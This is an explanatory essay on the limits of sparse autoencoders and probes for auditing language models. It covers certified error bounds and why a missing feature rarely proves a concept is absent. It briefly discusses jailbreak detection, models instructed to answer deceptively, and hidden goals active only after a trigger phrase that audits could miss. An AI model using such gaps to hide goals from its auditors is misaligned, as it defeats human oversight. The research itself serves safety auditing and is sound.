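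Small errors become a serious problem when a proof has to combine them. The matrix that determines how numbers attend to one another is a product of several matrices, and it is close to a simple pattern, with one component about 620 times as large as the next. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up in real networks. If so, a better explanation alone won't be enough to prove useful guarantees for larger models, and they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case.

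### Extending proofs to larger models

The models in that experiment had no MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies an MLP in a network that does modular addition and finds that it approximately computes an integral. Checking an MLP on n inputs normally takes about n · d_mlp · d_model operations, where d_mlp is the number of neurons and d_model is the length of an activation. The aim is to use the explanation to reduce this to roughly d_mlp · d_model + n. With 10,000 inputs, 512 neurons and activations of 128 entries, that would be about 76,000 operations instead of 655 million.

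Both of these networks needed a proof written by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tries to construct one automatically from a crosscoder's multi-layer dictionary. At each MLP neuron, the proof keeps only the feature with the largest contribution and treats the rest as error. In a standard crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the largest feature accounted for 30% of the total contribution at a neuron on average. A training penalty raised this share to 80% but also increased reconstruction loss by 20%. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model, meaning they rule nothing out. The proof for attention is also incomplete.

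Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a less ambitious goal. Instead of proving that a model is accurate, they certify that an SAE's error stays small throughout a region of activations. The region is a box around a real activation, and the certificate is a number δ such that

|x_i − x̂_i| ≤ δ for every entry i and every activation x in the box

A verification program calculates a range guaranteed to contain every possible error, so δ holds even for untested activations. The table shows the median δ for an SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 and for a version retrained to make the error easier to certify. The radius is how far each entry may move from its original value.

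| Radius of the box | Certified δ, original SAE | Certified δ, retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Making the box 50 times as wide raises the certified limit for the original SAE almost 5,000-fold. Replacing words with synonyms typically changed some entry by about 0.7, so a box that contains real variations of a sentence can't be small. Ladner and Althoff therefore fit a separate box to each sentence, with a different width for each entry. In those boxes, retraining reduced the typical limit by about 90%.

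Retraining makes the SAE do almost three times worse in the first row, where the box is so small that the limit is close to the SAE's error on the original sentence. Ladner and Althoff describe the loss of ordinary accuracy as slight, which is hard to reconcile with this row.

Even a small δ allows a long error vector. If each of the 768 entries in a GPT-2 activation vector is off by 0.1, the error has length 0.1 × √768 ≈ 2.8. Ladner and Althoff also caution that an SAE can reconstruct activations closely and still have too few features to represent some unsafe concept.

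### Why a search sets only a lower limit

The verification program gives an upper bound on the worst error in a box. For a lower bound, Ladner and Althoff use an attack, which searches for an activation with as large an error as possible. For an SAE on Llama 3.2 1B, with sentences in which one word had changed, the attack typically found an error of 0.055 and the program certified an upper bound of 0.225. When a language model had rephrased the whole sentence, the bounds were 0.19 and 1.9. A better attack could raise the lower bound but could not reduce the upper one, because failing to find a larger error does not prove that none exists.

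The same applies to probes, which are small models trained to predict a concept from an activation or an error. For any function g that a probe computes from the error, and any concept C,

I(g(e); C) ≤ I(e; C)

where I is mutual information, as before. A successful probe therefore shows that the error contains at least a certain amount of information about the concept. An unsuccessful probe shows only that this kind of probe did not find it with the data available.

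Searching the error with a second SAE has the same limitation. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on the two parts of the error and found some structure in each, which is evidence of what the error contains. They also found that activations predict the size of the nonlinear error less well than the sizes of other components, and suggest that this error may contain fewer unlearned features. That is a reasonable guess, but weaker prediction does not put an upper bound on the number of those features.

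An upper limit has to cover every possible way of reading the error, and general limits are very large. An activation with 2,304 entries of 16 bits each can take at most 2^36,864 values. The error is a function of the activation, so it can hold at most 36,864 bits, enough for about 4,600 characters of plain text. Useful limits have to come from knowledge of the later layers, as in the proofs above, or from restrictions on how precisely those layers can read small differences.

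### Which bounds survive a change of data

Averages carry over to new text only if it resembles the old. Let r be the largest factor by which any input becomes more common. Then

average squared error on the new text ≤ r × average squared error on the old text

Limits from Chebyshev's inequality that use the residual's mean square grow by the same factor. A concept that appears on one token in 100,000 in general text might appear on one in 100 in a technical field, which would make r at least 1,000. A user can put a rare phrase in every prompt, so r has no realistic limit for a system that anyone may try to manipulate.

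Coefficient bounds are at least as fragile, since the slope and all the shares of variance can change with the data. Editing the model can cause a similar problem, because an edit may produce activations unlike any in the sample. In the small test groups that Guo and colleagues used, the differences between natural activations spanned at most ten dimensions, and steering edits typically lay almost entirely outside those dimensions. They proved that recorded data cannot determine the effect of such an edit, even assuming a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. A limit on the gradient itself would help, because with a Lipschitz constant K, an edit Δ can change the output by at most K · ‖Δ‖, whatever text the model is reading.

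Bounds based on the residual's length hold for new text as long as K covers the new activations and someone measures the new errors. An FVU from the old text can't replace that measurement. A certified region also keeps its guarantee, because the certificate covers every activation in the region however often it occurs, but activations from new sentences may fall outside the region.

The answers that a compact proof certifies as correct remain correct under any input distribution, but the overall accuracy it guarantees can change. Gross and colleagues calculated their guarantees for equally likely inputs. Their proof with a guarantee of 0.953 leaves at most 4.7% of those inputs uncertified. If some inputs became ten times as common, the uncertified share could grow to 47%, which would lower the guarantee to 0.53. If some became about 21 times as common, uncertified inputs could make up all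 the data, and the guarantee would fall to zero.

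## Does the lack of a feature show that a concept is absent?

The bounds in the previous section seldom rule out a particular concept. An auditor who searches an SAE's dictionary for a concept X, finds nothing and reports that the model lacks X usually relies on a simpler argument:

1. If the model represented X, some feature would show it.
2. No feature shows it.
3. Therefore, the model does not represent X.

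The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises can fail.

A search can miss a feature that exists because people usually search the features' labels, which may be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested how well single features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B worked as yes-or-no classifiers. One feature identified items connected with Italy with an AUC of 0.989. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for "Italy" would have missed it. Testing every feature on examples of the concept avoids this mistake.

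The first premise concerns what Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) call sensitivity, the probability that a feature is active when its concept is present. Researchers more often check the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active, which Anthropic calls specificity and statisticians usually call precision. Looking through the texts on which a feature is active checks only specificity.

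Measuring a feature's sensitivity, or how often it is active when its concept is present, requires texts that contain the concept, whether or not the feature is active on them. Anthropic's team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets for each of four concepts, but found too few about the Golden Gate Bridge to test the feature for it. The results suggested that several features together represent a broad topic, in which case no single feature is sensitive to all of it.

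### Features too rare to learn

In the same updates, Chris Olah argues that most features may be too rare for an SAE to learn. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs with up to 34 million features that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Olah writes that one SAE resolved 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and about which streets cross. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks like these, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion.

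An auditor who searched the dictionary for one of these coffee shops would find no feature for it and might conclude that Claude had never heard of it, but asking Claude would show that this was wrong.

The estimate of a billion assumes that every coffee shop has its own feature. A model could instead represent each shop by combining features for coffee, the neighbourhood and the words in the shop's name. That would need far fewer features, but a search for a feature specific to one shop would fail.

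Olah calls these rare features "dark matter", a term Engels and colleagues use for unexplained variance. Unexplained variance depends on how large and how frequent the errors are, whereas Olah is counting concepts. Because a rare concept adds almost nothing to unexplained variance, an SAE could explain 99% of the variance and still lack features for most of the model's concepts. Another SAE could have a feature for every concept and still leave 20% of the variance unexplained because the activations contain dense noise. Olah leaves open whether more efficient training methods could find the rare features.

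### Common concepts without their own feature

A concept can also lack a feature because of the SAE's training objective. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studies an idealised SAE that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total strength of its features. At the optimum, no feature can be active only when another is. All labradors are dogs, so an optimal SAE cannot have both a "dog" feature and a "labrador" feature that is active alongside it, even if the model represents both concepts.

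Suppose "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for a labrador is their sum. Using both features takes a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points along the sum reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Because training penalizes total strength, the SAE learns one feature for labradors and another for all other dogs. With a larger dictionary, it may learn a feature for each breed and none for dogs in general.

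Concepts that matter to auditors may have the same structure. For example, a model would represent "deceiving an evaluator" only when it also represented an evaluator, so the SAE might merge the two.

Dorrell also shows that an optimal dictionary can leave a concept in the error if that concept varies widely while each learned feature is inactive. Even perfect training therefore doesn't guarantee that the SAE will learn it. These results are for an idealised objective and may not apply exactly to TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

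The SAE's training text matters too. Dorrell tested the rule about pairs of features on an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs on text like the SAE's training data. Some pairs violated the rule on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Kantamneni and colleagues give a more direct example, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature was completely inactive on the French phrase.

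Some concepts are hard to recognise from any one feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that when several features cover different parts of a curved concept, inspecting the features one at a time will not reveal the concept. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), an SAE's encoder can also activate the wrong features even when the reconstruction is good, especially if concepts are correlated or hierarchical.

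Researchers know the true features in artificial data, so they can measure how many an SAE misses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Recovering features from real activations may be easier or harder, but these rates are far below the near-complete recovery that the first premise requires.

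### Probes on features and on raw activations

Researchers can test the first premise on a real model by running a probe for X on the raw activations. If the probe detects X but no feature does, the lack of a feature does not show that information about X is absent.

The gap between probes and SAEs appears even under favourable conditions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trained probes on artificial activations to detect the 4,096 most common known features. The probes achieved an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted errors in the model's estimate of direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the tests for that task.

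In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar gap for a concept that matters to safety. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests included jailbreaks, text added to get around a model's refusals. Others quoted harmful text for a harmless purpose, such as counting its words. The final test used different datasets and new jailbreaks.

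- Probes on the raw activations were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks.
- The best single feature could not fit even the training data.
- Probes that used about 20 features fitted the training data but did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks.
- Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

An auditor who relied on single features could have concluded that the model does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Smith and colleagues offer two explanations. The SAE may have failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, or the model may have no such concept and the probe may combine many other concepts. Even under the second explanation, the model would have information about harmful intent, though not as a single concept.

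Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 113 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five methods that used the raw activations, then tested whether having SAE probes available would help someone who chose the best method on validation data. SAE probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. On average, they also did not help with little training data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse when the type of text changed.

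Engels's thesis concludes from these experiments that SAEs may not capture a language model's "true ontology". Sam Marks, who co-led the work on sparse feature circuits, disagrees with this kind of reading. Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because a classifier based on a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that the large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

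Marks is right that failing to beat a baseline does not show that a concept is missing. But Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the SAE's full reconstructions, not just on a few features. Those probes still did worse than probes on the raw activations, so the SAE had lost some relevant information or made it harder to read. The size of the loss is unclear, because they describe the reconstruction probes as "significantly worse" in their summary and "slightly worse" in the main text.

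### Where SAE features did better

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests about biological weapons. On requests translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64, a classifier using SAE features had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one using raw activations. On requests written by people, the classifier using raw activations did slightly better.

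The SAE that produced the 0.96 result was trained on a mixture that was 90% biology text. An auditor can likewise train an SAE on data weighted toward a concept named in advance, but not toward one that nobody suspects.

Bricken and colleagues' SAE probes did best when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, and the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time against raw-activation probes that used only the last token. When the raw-activation probes could also combine information from the whole prompt, the SAE probes won only 8.7% of the time.

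Features also helped researchers find problems in their data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical sentences that often conflicted with the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Three language models flagged 25% of the labels as wrong, and on those examples this single feature outperformed every trained probe. Its accuracy over the whole dataset was about the same as theirs, so it must have done worse than the probes on the correctly labelled sentences. A feature for question marks led Smith and colleagues to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed this clue before the final comparison, which probably helped the raw-activation probes too.

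These successes fit the argument in a position paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. One informative feature is enough to discover a concept, but a missing feature shows that a concept is absent only if the dictionary would have captured the concept had it been present.

### What a probe on the error shows

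Bricken and colleagues found that probes trained on the reconstruction error alone did about as well as those trained on features or raw activations. They did not investigate why, but they suggest that the SAE underestimates its features' strengths and leaves traces of them in the error. If an SAE returns only 90% of a feature's strength, as in an earlier example, the other 10% stays in the error. A probe can make up for this weaker signal with larger weights if the rest of the error does not obscure it.

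A probe that detects a concept in an SAE's reconstruction error shows that the error contains information about the concept, but the SAE may have learned the concept too. The evidence that the concept is missing from the SAE's dictionary would be stronger if an equally well-trained probe failed on the reconstruction.

The AI Safety Camp team that studied error nodes in Gemma 2 2B also compared such probes. It used statements by "Alice" or "Bob" about which country a city is in. It trained some probes to detect simple facts, such as whether the statement was true, and others to detect combinations of two facts, such as whether exactly one of "Alice is speaking" and "the statement is true" held. The hypothesis was that SAEs leave such combinations in the error. Probes detected the combinations more accurately in the error than in the reconstruction, but accuracy on the reconstruction was also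 high.

Probes for the simple facts also did better on the error, even compared with the full activation, which was suspicious. The team then ran error probes on tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. With the original training method, probes again did best on the error. With standard logistic regression, every probe improved, and those trained on the full activation did best. The error's apparent advantage therefore probably came from poor training settings, and its smaller size may have contributed.

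Information in an activation may also be just a copy of the prompt. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model played a game in which its instructions stated a secret bit. A probe recovered the bit with an AUC of 1.000, but the paper cautions that the probe may have been reading a retained copy of the instructions rather than something the model had computed.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. A probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They ranked the SAE's features once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

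| What Tiwari and colleagues removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6–7% |
| 16 random features | about 1% |

The most aligned features made up more than twice as much of the activation's length as the features high on both lists, so the size of the edit does not explain the difference. The model used the probe's direction, but how closely a feature matched the probe poorly predicted whether it affected the model's answers.

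A similar test could show whether a model uses information in the error. If w is a unit vector in the probe's direction, replacing the activation x with x − (w · e)w removes only the part of the error e that the probe reads. If this changes the output more than removing an equally large random part of the error does, the model probably uses that part. When the AI Safety Camp team tried steering with its truth probes, the one trained on the error was less effective than the others.

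### Can several methods support an absence claim together?

A defender of absence claims could accept that SAEs miss many concepts but argue that nobody should rely on an SAE alone. If a search of the features, a probe and tests of the model's behaviour all find nothing, the evidence that the concept is absent might be strong.

Its strength depends on the probability m that every method would miss X if the model represented it. If p is the probability of X before the tests, and the methods never raise false alarms, then

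P(X is present, given that nothing was found) = p · m / (p · m + 1 − p)

The table starts from p = 50%.

| Evidence | Chance of missing X (m) | Probability of X after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE that recovers 9% of features | 91% | 48% |
| One method that detects 70% of such concepts | 30% | 23% |
| Three such methods with independent failures | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Three such methods that fail on the same concepts | 30% | 23% |
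| Three such methods, with 10% of concepts never active during testing and otherwise independent failures | 11% | 10% |

If a search recovers as few features as the SAEs did in the artificial test, failing to find a concept is almost no evidence that it is absent. Three better methods can provide strong evidence, but only if they fail for different reasons. In the last row, even a hundred methods would leave a 9% probability that the concept is present, because none of them can detect a concept that is never active during testing. For example, every method could miss a hidden goal that the model represents only after a particular phrase.

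Methods that read the same activations may well fail together. Bricken and colleagues hoped that their classifiers' failures would not correlate strongly with failures of other safeguards, such as further training. But when they added requests for academic formatting to 300 harmful prompts, both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier classified almost all of them as harmless. Both were trained on data in which academic formatting usually accompanied harmless requests.

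Searching a model's training data is more independent because it does not use activations. Marks reports that this worked well in an auditing game, in which investigators look for a hidden objective that others trained into a model.

The calculation also requires each method's detection rate for concepts like X. Researchers can estimate this by planting a concept in a model and checking whether the methods find it, although a planted concept may be easier to detect than one that arises naturally. Probes also need labelled examples, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that nobody may have examples of deception from a model that has not yet been caught deceiving.

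### How researchers word absence claims

When an SAE has no feature for a concept, careful authors claim only that the concept is missing from the SAE's dictionary. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched an SAE with 32,768 features for signs that a model was refusing to answer or making something up. It reports that the dictionary "contains a refusal register but no confabulation marker". The model may still represent confabulation in a direction outside the dictionary. The SAE was also trained on the base model, while the experiments used the instruction-tuned version, so it may have missed concepts that appeared only in the later training. The paper checks how well the SAE reconstructs the instruction-tuned model's activations, but an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss a rare concept.

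The neutrino paper makes an even narrower claim, that no single feature passed its validation criteria. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that current SAEs "do not find the 'concepts' required" to detect harmful intent. None of these statements is a claim that a model lacks a concept.
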